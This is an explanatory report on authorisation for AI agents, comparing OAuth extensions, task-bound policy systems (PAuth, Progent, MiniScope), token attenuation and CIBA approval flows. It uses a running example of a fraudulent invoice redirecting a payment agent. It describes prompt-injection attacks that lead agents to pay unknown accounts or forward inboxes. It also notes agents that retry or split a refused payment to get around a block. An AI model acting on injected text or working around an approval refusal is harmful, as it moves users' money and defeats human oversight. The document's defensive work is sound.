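Under Cross App Access, an administrator, not the employee, decides whether to connect each service, so the consent screen "is no longer where access gets decided" (WorkOS, *Inside the ID-JAG*, 2026). The administrator approves an MCP server once, and it connects when an employee first logs in, with permissions based on their groups and roles.

Companies have good reasons for this. The accounts belong to Mara's employer, which is entitled to decide what software may read them, and an administrator can examine a supplier more carefully than an employee who wants to get on with her work. It also stops employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. For consumer applications, however, the extension's documentation calls user-by-user consent "ideal" because it lets people control what has access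 to their data.

But a consent screen appeared when someone wanted to connect a particular service, often with a task in mind, and central policy does not replace that. Mara's role may entitle her to read invoices, edit supplier records and export the payroll. If her agent inherits all of these permissions at login, it can reach the payroll while handling an invoice that only requires the supplier records, and so can anyone who manipulates the agent. An administrator could write a narrower policy for agents than for the people they serve, and both authorisation servers in the scheme can grant fewer permissions than requested. It is uncertain whether companies will do this, because their existing groups and roles describe what employees need for their jobs rather than what an agent needs for one task.

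An API can still require the client to send the user back to log in. IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2022), a draft of what became RFC 9470, describes how the API can reject a token because the login behind it was too old or too weak. If Mara's bank did this for large payments, the agent could not pay on Sunday until she had logged in again. The new token would show that she had logged in recently, but not that she had seen the account number.

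### Published standards and unfinished drafts

The claim that the pieces already exist is partly true. Published standards provide mechanisms for separate identities, restricted tokens and detailed permissions, but much of the work on connecting agents across companies is still in draft.

| Mechanism | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | RFC 8693 | Published 2020 |
| Tokens restricted to one API | RFC 8707 | Published 2020 |
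| Tokens tied to a TLS certificate | RFC 8705 | Published 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | RFC 9396 | Published 2023 |
| DPoP | RFC 9449 | Published 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF working-group draft | Unfinished |
| Identity chaining across domains | IETF working-group draft | Version 12, May 2026 |
| Cross App Access | IETF working-group draft | Version 4, May 2026 |
| General guidance for agents | Individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Version 3, July 2026 |

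Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. A working-group draft has more standing because the relevant IETF group has agreed to work on it, though the group can still change it. The MCP extension is therefore "stable" in MCP's terms, but it depends on the ID-JAG, which is not yet a standard. The document by Kasselman and colleagues has the least formal standing. It is an individual submission meant to be informational, so nobody will have to follow it even if the IETF publishes it.

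### Where the standards stop

Even South does not think current OAuth is enough for unattended work. The difficulty is partly technical, since an access token can expire before a long task ends. An agent may also find, hours into a task, that it needs an approval nobody gave at the start. South suggests CIBA, a standard for asking for a user's consent on another device. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend it, but concede that it was not designed for confirmations needed in the middle of a task.

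An agent's identity is harder to verify across organisations. Inside one company, an infrastructure system such as SPIFFE, which both South and Kasselman's group discuss, can observe where a program is running and issue it a short-lived identity on that basis. A supplier or a bank cannot observe the company's infrastructure, so it has to rely on someone else's claim about what the agent is. Cross App Access helps when both sides trust the same identity provider, but unrelated organisations often do not.

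South found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves several people at once. Suppose Mara's company puts an agent in a chat channel shared by the accounts team, and only Mara may see salaries. OAuth's "sub" field identifies one user. If the agent uses Mara's token to answer her question in the channel, everyone there can read any salaries in the reply. South advises matching the agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In this channel the agent would have to work with the permissions of the least trusted member, which would prevent the leak but make the agent less useful to Mara.

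Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, identify a gap that would remain even if every token were correct. Suppose an agent is authorised to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The token is valid, the price is within the limit and the provider delivers, so every check on the purchase passes. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which give the agent more authority than anyone intended. Some providers already guard against this. Zhu and Wang note that Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to start a machine and another to attach a particular role to it. They object, however, that each provider has its own version of this control and that none covers every kind of resource an agent might acquire.

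Kasselman and colleagues' framework also does not cover the step that matters most in Mara's case. An agent receives what they call a "mission", usually in ordinary language, and something has to turn it into a list of resources and permissions before the agent requests a token. OAuth can carry that list and services can enforce it, but neither can determine whether "pay supplier invoices" includes paying an account that nobody has seen before. If the agent's own language model draws up the list after reading the invoice, a fraudulent invoice can influence the permission as easily as it can influence the payment.

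## The case for permissions limited to the task and enforced outside the model

If someone fixes an agent's permissions on Friday, a fraudulent invoice that arrives on Sunday cannot change them. If software outside the language model then checks each payment against those permissions, the invoice may fool the agent without moving any money. Several research groups want to authorise agents this way. They argue that even a carefully chosen OAuth scope lists the operations an application may perform, whereas the user authorised one task.

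Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from its operands, such as 100 dollars and Bob. A scope covers only the operator. A bank could offer narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to 500 dollars, but recipients and amounts combine in too many ways to list. Some values also aren't known when the user gives her instruction. If she asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, the amount depends on what Citi reports. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) can name a payee and an amount, but Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own authorisation. Their objection is strongest for values computed during the task, because a RAR permission can also include limits the user sets in advance.

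### How PAuth turns a request into a permission

Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, a system that treats the user's request as the permission. Each service works out which calls the request implies and asks the user about any other call. Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of her request, so that the agent cannot alter it. A relay program sends the text to every connected service, with descriptions of the tools they all offer.
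2. At each service, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The model reads only the request and the tool descriptions, so a web page or an email cannot give it instructions. The service checks the program's form and lets the model try again up to twice. If every attempt fails, the request authorises nothing.
3. The service never runs this program. Ordinary code extracts from it the conditions for each call that the service might receive. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice.
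4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in an "envelope", a signed record that ties the figure to the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches Citi's envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature and compares the transfer with its own slice.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
require   balance > 1000
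allow     Chase.transfer(from: my Chase account,
                         to: Citi,
                         amount: balance / 4)
```

The balance is over 1,000 dollars and a quarter of it is 300 dollars, so Chase accepts the transfer. If the agent had sent 301 dollars, or 300 dollars to someone else, Chase would have asked the user about that payment. PAuth never refuses a call on its own authority. When Sharma and colleagues report that it "blocked" a call, they mean that the user would have been asked about it.

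Only the second step uses a language model, so an attacker who completely controls the agent still cannot change the arithmetic at Chase. However, every service has to run its own model and receives the full text of the request, including the parts that concern other companies.

Some requests refer to information stored elsewhere, such as "the third email address in my contacts file". The translation then contains a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the service always prompts the user. The agent can avoid the prompt by looking up the address beforehand, adding it to the request, highlighted, and having the user sign the new version.

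### Checks between the agent and its tools

PAuth requires services to install new software. Two other systems leave the services unchanged and place a check between the agent and its tools, though they work at different levels of detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes five levels at which least privilege can apply: the list of tools an agent has, the use of a tool at a particular step, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back and the authority a sub-agent receives.

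*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the arguments in an agent's tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values in the call, for example that Slack messages may go only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns the reason to the agent, so that it can try something else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

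Their running example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails on the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to compare the calls allowed by the old policy P with those allowed by the proposed policy P′. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically if

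A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise needs approval. Adding Slack is an expansion. Restricting it to the user's own handle, once the agent has found it, is a narrowing. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model might fall for it and propose a rule that permits this, but the solver would classify the proposal as an expansion. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It protects the user only as well as the approver does, and Progent can be set to approve every expansion automatically.

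*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth's scopes and tries to choose them well. It takes each service's list of scopes and the API methods they cover, and treats a scope that covers more methods as broader. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope searches for the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in it. It prompts the user for any permission she has not yet granted, much as a phone does before an application uses the camera. It also keeps her credentials away from the agent and forwards only the calls that her permissions cover.

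MiniScope does not stop a manipulated agent from making extra calls within a scope the user has already granted, so it would let Mara's agent pay the new account. Zhu and colleagues accept this in order to ask the user fewer questions.

### Rules and the places that enforce them

Companies already have several ways of writing access rules. In role-based access control, Mara may pay invoices because she belongs to the accounts team. Attribute-based control adds conditions on the person, the object, the action and the circumstances, such as an amount below 5,000 euros. Relationship-based control follows links between people and things, so Mara may read a document because she owns its folder. Google's Zanzibar system uses relationship-based control, and Ibrahim and Li build on an open-source counterpart called OpenFGA. They add delegation as another link, from user to agent, with conditions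 such as an expiry time. An agent could then inherit Mara's access to proposals but not to budgets, and the company would not have to rewrite its document rules.

In software that applies such rules, a policy decision point decides whether a request is allowed, and a policy enforcement point intercepts the request and lets it through or blocks it. Separating them lets one set of rules serve many applications. But the rules have no effect on a request that bypasses the enforcement point. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent, when it runs as a proxy in front of an agent's tool servers, cannot control tools built into the agent.

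Where the check runs also matters. At PocketOS, a check on the agent's side would have had to recognise the deletion inside whatever general-purpose tool the agent was using, whereas one at the hosting provider would have received a plain request to delete a volume.

Developers who want a check on the agent's side often have to add it themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but the audit found that they do not check whether each call is authorised, given its actual arguments.

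### Mara's instruction as a policy

Mara's company could turn her Friday instruction into a policy like this:

```
TASK       pay supplier invoices for Mara
VALID      Friday 17:00 to Sunday 24:00

ALLOW      a bank payment
  IF       the payee is a supplier in the accounting system
  AND      the account number matches the supplier's record
           as it stood on Friday at 17:00
  AND      no earlier payment covers this invoice
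  AND      this payment + payments made or pending <= 5,000 EUR

FORBID     changes to suppliers' account numbers

OTHERWISE  hold the payment and ask Mara
```

The 4,800 euro invoice meets every condition except the one on the account number, so the software holds the payment. It checks the number against Friday's records because a manipulated agent might otherwise change the supplier's record before paying an account that matches. The policy cannot establish whether the supplier really has changed banks. If it has, the supplier waits for its money until Mara answers.

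The bank does not have the company's supplier records, so the company would probably run this check itself, in a proxy that holds the bank token. The token would be as broad as before, and the agent must have no other route to the bank.

An automatically generated policy might be weaker. If Progent's model wrote the first rules from Mara's sentence alone, it might allow payments to any account, and the fraudulent payment would not require expanding the policy. Conditions in Progent's rules also refer only to the call under review, so something else would have to keep the running total.

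With PAuth, the outcome would depend on where the bank's model took the account number from. If its translation used the supplier's record, the payment would not match. If it relied on an agent's reading of the invoice text, the placeholder would lead to a question. The dangerous case is a structured invoice from a service that signs its data. The bank might then accept the payment, because an envelope would correctly prove that the account number came from the invoice, without showing that the number was right.

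### Passing on authority without enlarging it

Mara's agent might hand the payments to a sub-agent. Attenuation means narrowing a permission each time someone passes it on, so that it can never grow. With OAuth's token exchange, the agent has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token. With some other tokens, the holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone.

Macaroons, a design from 2014, are bearer tokens with conditions called caveats, and a service accepts the token only if every caveat holds. The service computes a keyed checksum (an HMAC) from a secret key K and the token's identifier. Each new caveat uses the previous checksum as its key:

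```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 5000 EUR")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "account = NL00EXMP0123456789")
```

The agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the caveats and the last checksum, s2. The sub-agent can compute s3 to add a further restriction, but it cannot work back from s2 to s1 to remove the account number. The service holds K, so it can recompute the whole chain. Biscuits, a later design, use public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without holding a secret that would also let it create one. They express conditions in a small logic language.

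Attenuation does not settle how much authority the first token should carry. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes by comparing their meaning with the subtask and passes them on in Macaroons. The selection may be too broad, but the cryptography prevents a sub-agent from passing on more authority than it received. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository. The agent requests a sub-agent's permissions in the same call that assigns the subtask, so a manipulated agent could ask for too much, but it could not get more than the ceiling allows.

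Sharma and colleagues add that a caveat is fixed when the holder passes the token on. It can set a maximum of 300 dollars, but not a maximum of a quarter of a balance that nobody has looked up yet.

### One purchase, two sub-agents

Attenuation also fails to protect a shared limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and that agent authorises two purchasing agents to buy one each. Neither purchasing agent has more authority than the agent that delegated to it, but together they can buy two items.

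A shared record of how much of the limit remains prevents this. Before a purchase, the system checks the remaining quantity and reserves part of it in one indivisible ("atomic") step. If these were separate steps, both sub-agents could find one item remaining before either reserved it. A single step lets only one of them reserve the last item. The same applies to Mara's 5,000 euro limit if two sub-agents pay invoices at the same time.

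Sub-agents can also overspend by retrying an order. Suppose the first one sends its order and receives no reply, so it can't tell whether the purchase went through. If it repeats the order with the same identifier, a shop that supports this can recognise the duplicate. Distributed systems have long used this technique, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may react to the timeout by making a new plan. It may split the order or choose another tool, so the identifier no longer matches. The system therefore has to keep the reservation until it learns what happened to the first order, which may delay useful work. Withdrawing the agent's permission would block another attempt but would not cancel an order already sent.

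PAuth seems to let an agent repeat a permitted payment. Sharma and colleagues write that no permission remains once the task is done, but the check they describe accepts any call that matches a rule and does not count earlier matches. The kinds of adversarial call they tested did not include a simple repeat of a permitted payment.

Zhu and Wang extend shared limits to things an agent acquires, such as cloud computers, accounts and credentials. A spending limit does not control these well, because an agent allowed one active worker could enrol four free ones under different names, or get a refund for a purchase and keep the credential that came with it. In their system, a broker first reserves any money or quota the acquisition needs. It then puts the acquired resource in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it, and checks the provider's records to establish what the resource can do. It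 activates the resource only if everything active for the task would then stay within the user's limits. New names and new grants do not reset the count. The limits can also cover combinations, so an agent might be allowed to read sensitive data or to publish outside the company, but not to hold both permissions at once.

PAuth would check whether a purchase matched the user's request, while Zhu and Wang's system checks whether the agent may use what the purchase delivered.

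### What the tests measured

Two of the evaluations rely on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks that include indirect prompt injections. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios and five attack templates. For PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted AgentDojo's tasks, added five shopping tasks and called the result AuthBench.

| System | Test | Baseline | Legitimate work | Unauthorised actions | Cost |
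|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth, Sharma and colleagues | AuthBench: 100 tasks, 634 scripted calls | Plain OAuth scopes, which accept altered amounts and payees | 71 of 100 tasks ran without a question as first worded, 100 of 100 after rewriting | Stopped all 634 | $0.002 to $0.038 per task in model fees, which each server pays |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo and ASB | The same agents without a defence | Close to the baseline | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | 6% of policy updates needed approval |
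| MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | A language model choosing the permissions | The baseline found the smallest permissions in 20% to 83% of cases | Measured excess permissions, not attacks | Up to 7% more running time, and a simulated confirmation rate of 18% to 60% |
| Resource activation, Zhu and Wang | Prepared event sequences for five kinds of resource | None comparable | Accepted 20 of 20 | Rejected 40 of 40 | Local timings only |

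None of these headline results comes from an attacker who adapted to the defence. The team replayed a correct run and then directly issued AuthBench's 634 calls, which changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. The lack of adaptive attacks matters less for PAuth than for a defence that relies on a model's judgement, because PAuth's final check does not depend on how a wrong call arose. An adaptive attacker would more likely target the text the user signs, for instance by planting a false address for the agent to copy into the request.

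GPT-4.1 translated the requests in the main PAuth runs, and three other models (GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Sonnet-4.5) made no errors on the subsets they received. Two authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them faithful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks suited the system, because most were unambiguous and every tool they needed was available. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three calls, so approving each call separately would have been a lot of work for the user.

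Progent's 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well a language model wrote the rules, not Progent's central guarantee. In the main tests, GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the rules, and Progent automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user, so the solver stopped nothing. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was the most secure of the fully automatic settings, and human review reduced the rate to zero. Shi and colleagues also report that Progent substantially reduced the success of an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes.

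The absolute benefit is smaller with a model that resists injection better. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. That is still a large proportional reduction, but current models may start from a lower rate.

In MiniScope's evaluation of how much permission an agent receives, proprietary models chose the smallest set of permissions in 70% to 83% of cases and open-source models in 20% to 34%, which is a reason not to leave the choice to a model. MiniScope also identified six real connectors that had more access than they needed. Its figures on user effort come from a simulation of three months of Gmail use, and a rate near 60% would be a heavy burden on users.

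Zhu and Wang's sequences test whether their software follows its own rules. They also ran 18 staged cases with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The two legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. The proofs assume that every acquisition and later use passes through the broker, which a company would find hard to guarantee.

### Who writes the policy

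When Shi and colleagues added hand-written policies on ASB, attack success fell to zero. But they had studied the benchmark, and a company would have to write policies for tasks it had not yet seen. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent, warns that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. It adds that malicious tool results may cause automatic updates to relax the restrictions. Progent's solver check addresses this danger only if the approver refuses harmful expansions of the agent's permissions.

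PAuth uses the user's request in place of a separate policy. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous requests as a different problem with its own solutions, and they are right that a scope is too broad even for a perfectly clear request. But 29 of their 100 tasks, as originally worded, left out details or pointed to information elsewhere. One asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The rewritten version gave her name, her email address and two channels. In practice the agent, which PAuth does not trust, would propose such wording, and the user would have to notice a wrong address before signing. Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth must rely on the user to review every task carefully.

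The translation can also go wrong. Sharma and colleagues answer that a faulty rule will rarely match a harmful call by chance, so most errors lead to an unnecessary question rather than a loss. This is convincing for random errors, such as a wrong digit in an account number, but less so for plausible misreadings. The agent's model may misread the request in the same way as the bank's model and then make the call that the faulty rule allows.

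PAuth and Progent assume that the request itself is harmless. MiniScope does not, because users sometimes paste text from web pages into their instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that under PAuth, a manipulated prompt could lead to a broader slice than the user intended.

### Changing plans and broad services

A permission fixed at the start suits a task whose steps are already known. Mara does not know on Friday how many invoices will arrive, and PAuth's restricted programs have no open-ended loops, so its model has to write out each repeated step separately. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to respond by planning further ahead and submitting larger tasks for signature. That works for a purchase with a known budget, but less well for an investigation in which each document determines what to read next.

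Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first. The agent would use what it learned to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it found none. They also point out that even the minimum permissions for a plan may be far more than the task needs. For example, an agent could write a report from approved records on the company's own computers, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan might need all of its permissions, so MiniScope would grant them if the user agreed.

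How narrow a permission can be also depends on the scopes a service offers. MiniScope can only choose among existing scopes, so it could not narrow the travel service's access to Gmail. There may also be no single smallest choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines scope catalogues in which two permissions may both be minimal although neither contains the other, and notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique.

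If a service issues only broad tokens, a company can use a proxy that holds the token and forwards only the calls a policy allows. Sharma and colleagues propose this for websites that don't adopt PAuth, and acknowledge that security then depends on the proxy. A proxy that holds tokens for many services would also be a valuable target for attackers, as Drift's store of refresh tokens was.

### Evidence that would decide between the two views

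Sharma and colleagues compared PAuth with plain scopes, and Shi and colleagues compared Progent with prompt-based defences and injection detectors. Neither comparison shows how well a strict OAuth profile would have worked. A fairer test would run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with services that use Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), short-lived tokens and an extra permission for new payees, and once with services that enforce a policy for the task. The attackers would know which defence they faced and could target the program that writes the policy.

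A test of a defence needs to count more than successful attacks, because a defence can look safe when it refuses useful work or when nobody has attacked the permissions it leaves open. *Ajar* (2026) measures the second problem by proposing calls that a task does not need and recording what share of them a defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do. It also records the share of necessary calls that the defence allows. In a trial of five defences on AgentDojo, two differed by less than 0.009 in the weighted share of unneeded calls they allowed, but by 37 percentage points in tasks completed. The weighted share also varied with the model that made the decisions and between runs on identical input.

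The result would probably depend on how often users know the details of a sensitive action in advance. If they can usually name the payees and a maximum amount at the start, a strict OAuth profile could provide most of the protection using existing standards. If the details often depend on information from other services, OAuth would have to interrupt the user repeatedly, and the case for something like PAuth would be stronger. Records of real agent use could show which situation is more common, but few are public. Zhu and colleagues generated MiniScope's test requests with a language model for that reason and because of privacy concerns about real user data.

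## The case for asking a person before each sensitive action

Mara may be able to find out whether the supplier has really changed banks, which could not be determined from the policy. She could ring the supplier on the number in the company's own records, or she may remember a letter about the change that nobody entered in the accounting system. People who want agents to ask before each sensitive action have cases like this in mind, where the decision depends on information no policy contains.

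A company may also want a named employee to be responsible for a large transfer, even if software could check every fact about it. IBM makes this argument for a system it built with Auth0, an identity service owned by Okta, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. When an agent acts by itself, a login no longer shows who was responsible, so IBM wants the company to be able to prove who authorised the action. Yubico (2026) announced a similar product with Delinea, another security company, intended to prove that a verified person authorised an action as well as identify the agent that took it.

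The person who can approve an action is often away, so Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* recommends asynchronous approval, in which the agent sends a request, continues with other work and acts on the answer when it arrives. The approval is also out-of-band: it travels over a channel separate from the agent's chat session, in case an attacker has compromised that session.

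Auth0 claims that even a compromised agent cannot carry out a sensitive action without explicit human approval. That is true only if the service refuses the action until it has proof of the approval. Albert Biketi, Yubico's chief product and technology officer, acknowledges that his own company's keys have the same limit: "Hardware attestation without runtime enforcement is a signature with no enforcement point."

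All three companies sell parts of such systems, and IBM describes a design but gives no results from its use. The case for approvals therefore rests mostly on how the mechanism works.

### How CIBA asks for consent

IBM and Auth0 use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets an application ask for a user's consent on another device, usually a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a final OpenID Foundation specification, defines CIBA. It has no RFC number, though some vendors' pages wrongly call it RFC 9126, which is a different OAuth extension, Pushed Authorization Requests.

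A CIBA request takes five steps:

1. The client sends a request straight to the authorisation server, without using the user's browser, and proves its own identity. The request lists the scopes it wants and contains exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as an email address or a signed record of an earlier login.
2. The client may add a binding message for the user to read, a user code that only she knows, and the number of seconds for which the request should stay open.
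3. The server checks the request and immediately returns a long random identifier for it, called "auth_req_id", with an expiry time.
4. The server contacts the user, authenticates her and obtains her decision. The specification leaves the choice of channel to the server.
5. If she agrees, the server issues an access token, an ID token that states who she is and, optionally, a refresh token. If she has not agreed, the client receives an error.

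The specification's examples are a caller to a call centre, a customer at a bank counter and a shopper who approves a card-terminal payment on her phone. All three users are taking part in the transaction when the request arrives. When an agent works through the weekend, its user may be away, and two of the optional fields suit that case poorly.

Fernandez and colleagues intended the binding message to link two screens. The shopper would see the same short code, such as W4SCT, on the terminal and on her phone, and would know that the request belonged to her purchase. Mara has no second screen on Sunday, so she would have nothing to compare a code with. Vendors now often use the message to describe the action instead. In WSO2's *Access Control for Ambient Agents*, a tutorial from another identity company, it gives the number of shares an agent wants to buy and their price. The client writes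 this description, so it is only as reliable as the client.

The user code stops strangers who know only someone's email address from sending requests to her phone. But the client has to ask her for the code every time and must not store it, so an agent working alone could not supply it. Fernandez and colleagues advise servers to exempt clients that have already established a secure session with the user. Mara's agent might qualify if she logged in to it on Friday.

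### Poll, ping and push delivery

The client also needs to find out what the user decided. When it registers with the server, it chooses one of three delivery modes:

- **Poll:** the client repeatedly asks the server for the result and quotes the request identifier. It must wait five seconds between attempts unless the server sets another interval, and longer if the server tells it to slow down.
- **Ping:** the server sends the request identifier to a web address that the client registered in advance. The client then collects the tokens.
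- **Push:** the server sends the tokens themselves to that address.

Push mode determines how the client gets its tokens. It is unrelated to push notifications, which are messages on the user's phone. Auth0's standard setup sends the user a push notification while the client uses poll mode.

Push mode carries an extra risk because the server delivers the tokens to whoever controls the registered address, whereas in the other two modes the client must authenticate itself to collect them. Fernandez and colleagues suggest issuing sender-constrained tokens, which an interceptor could not use without the client's private key.

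### What triggers a request and who receives it

In IBM's design, a policy engine checks every action the agent proposes. Routine actions proceed, but a high-risk one, such as a $500,000 transfer to a vendor, triggers a CIBA request to the person with authority to decide.

An API's refusal can also trigger the approval request. In WSO2's tutorial, an agent watches the stock market for an investor, Alice, whose policy requires her approval for any trade over $1,000. At three in the morning a share price drops and the agent tries to buy. Its token only lets it read prices, so the trading server refuses and returns the name of the missing scope, "stock:trade". The agent then sends a CIBA request, Alice approves it on her phone, and the agent tries again with a token that identifies both Alice and the agent.

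WSO2's scopes do not quite match Alice's policy. The server requires "stock:trade" for every trade, so she would get an approval request for a 50 dollar purchase as well as a 5,000 dollar one. To apply her limit, the server would have to check the amount. The tutorial also has the reader assign the agent a role that includes the trading scope. A company that copies this set-up should check that the agent cannot obtain the scope without a person's approval.

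The client decides whom to ask for approval. The sample code in Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* takes the approver's identifier from the login session. This is sensible because a manipulated language model could otherwise pick a more compliant approver.

Each CIBA request identifies one user, and the resulting token is for that user. This suits Alice, who is approving the use of her own account. It would be more awkward if Mara's company wanted the finance director to approve payments to new accounts, since the token would name the director as the user instead of Mara. Requiring two people to approve would take two requests and additional software to combine the answers.

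### Mara's payment as a CIBA request

Suppose the proxy that holds the company's bank token also acts as the CIBA client. On Sunday it holds back the payment to the new account and sends the company's authorisation server a request like this, in simplified form:

```
scope                  openid payments:approve
login_hint             mara@company.example
binding_message        Pay 4800 EUR to NEW supplier account?
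requested_expiry       43200
authorization_details  payee:   Familiar Supplier Ltd
                       account: NL00EXMP9876543210
                       amount:  4800.00 EUR
```

The last field uses Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), which Auth0 supports with CIBA but does not require. The proxy fills in the description from the payment it is holding. If the agent wrote the description instead, a misleading invoice might result in Mara reading only that a regular supplier was due its usual payment.

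The server returns a request identifier, confirms that the request will stay open for 12 hours and notifies Mara. She logs in, reads the details and rings the supplier on the number in the company's records. If the supplier confirms the new account, she approves. The proxy collects the access token, which serves here as proof of her approval, and sends the payment to the bank.

### Refusal, silence and expiry

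If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, Mara refuses. When the proxy next checks, the server returns the error "access_denied", and the proxy cancels the payment.

CIBA does not stop a client from asking again after a refusal. The proxy should therefore record the refusal against the invoice. Otherwise, the agent might split the payment in two or change its description, and keep asking until Mara approved one of the requests. Auth0's sample code reports a refusal to the language model as "The user has denied the request". The model may then try another way to finish the task, so the check that blocks the payment has to stay in place.

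If Mara does not answer, the server issues no token. It returns "authorization_pending" until the 12 hours are up and "expired_token" afterwards. A client that uses ping or push mode needs its own timer, because the server is not required to notify it when a request expires.

An unanswered request has to count as a no. The proxy asked because Mara's Friday instruction did not clearly cover the payment, and her silence adds nothing to that instruction. The proxy cannot tell why she has not answered. She may be asleep, or the email may be in her spam folder, which WSO2 advises readers to check. If silence meant yes, a thief could send his invoice late on Saturday night. Waiting is also less risky than paying, because the company can pay a genuine supplier on Monday but may never recover money it has sent to a thief.

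Waiting for approval can sometimes do harm. An agent that finds a server leaking customer records should not have to leave it connected until an administrator wakes up. The company can prepare for this by giving the agent advance permission for a limited and reversible step, such as disconnecting the server, so that nobody has to treat a missing reply as approval.

The right expiry time depends on the action. WSO2 sets it to 120 seconds, even though Alice is supposed to be asleep. A longer period would give her time to wake up, but the share price might have recovered by then, and she might approve a purchase that no longer made sense. Mara's invoice can wait much longer. If she only sees the request after it has expired, the proxy has to send a new one and can check that she has not already paid the invoice herself.

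The agent's software also has to handle the wait for approval. Auth0 warns that a process left running while it waits for an answer may crash or time out, and considers this approach useful only during development. By default, Auth0 interrupts the task and resumes it once the user has decided.

### Prompts in the chat and pages outside it

A prompt in the agent's chat is simpler than CIBA. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls a server's request for user input "elicitation". Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes, including form mode, in which the user answers inside the agent's application. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a server responds to a deletion request with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a yes-or-no field. The application shows the user the question, then repeats the original request with her answer attached.

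Mara would see such a prompt next to the conversation that led to it, without needing a second device. The prompt can withstand prompt injection as long as ordinary code in the application displays the question and records her click, so that the language model cannot answer for her. But the server relies on the application to report her answer correctly. A compromised application could return a "yes" without showing her anything, and the server could not detect this.

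In URL mode, the server sends a web address and a short explanation. The application must show the user the full address, ask before opening it, and open it in a browser window that neither the application nor the model can read. The user then deals directly with the web page. Model Context Protocol added this mode because servers had no standard way to handle sensitive interactions, and some might otherwise ask for API keys through ordinary forms. The mode also suits payments, which Barbettini (2026) uses as his example in *URL Elicitation deep dive*, where he argues that "some interactions are too sensitive to be chat messages".

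In URL mode, an "accept" response means only that the user agreed to open the page. A server that mistook it for approval would send Mara's money before she had read the account number. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the separate message that announced completion, so the application has to repeat its original request to learn the outcome, and the server checks whether the user has finished.

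The server must also verify who opens the page. Otherwise an attacker could start a request from his own account and send the link to another user of the same server. She might complete it, thinking she was connecting her own account, and the server would give the attacker access to her account at the outside service. Servers can prevent this by checking that the user logged in to the browser is the one who started the request.

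URL mode keeps Mara's answer away from the agent's application but relies on that application to show her the link. If she is not using it on Sunday, she will not see the request. With CIBA, the authorisation server can contact her even when she is away from the application.

| | Chat prompt (MCP form mode) | MCP URL mode | CIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person answers | In the agent's application | On a web page opened from the application | On her phone or in a browser |
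| Who contacts her | The application | The application | Usually the authorisation server |
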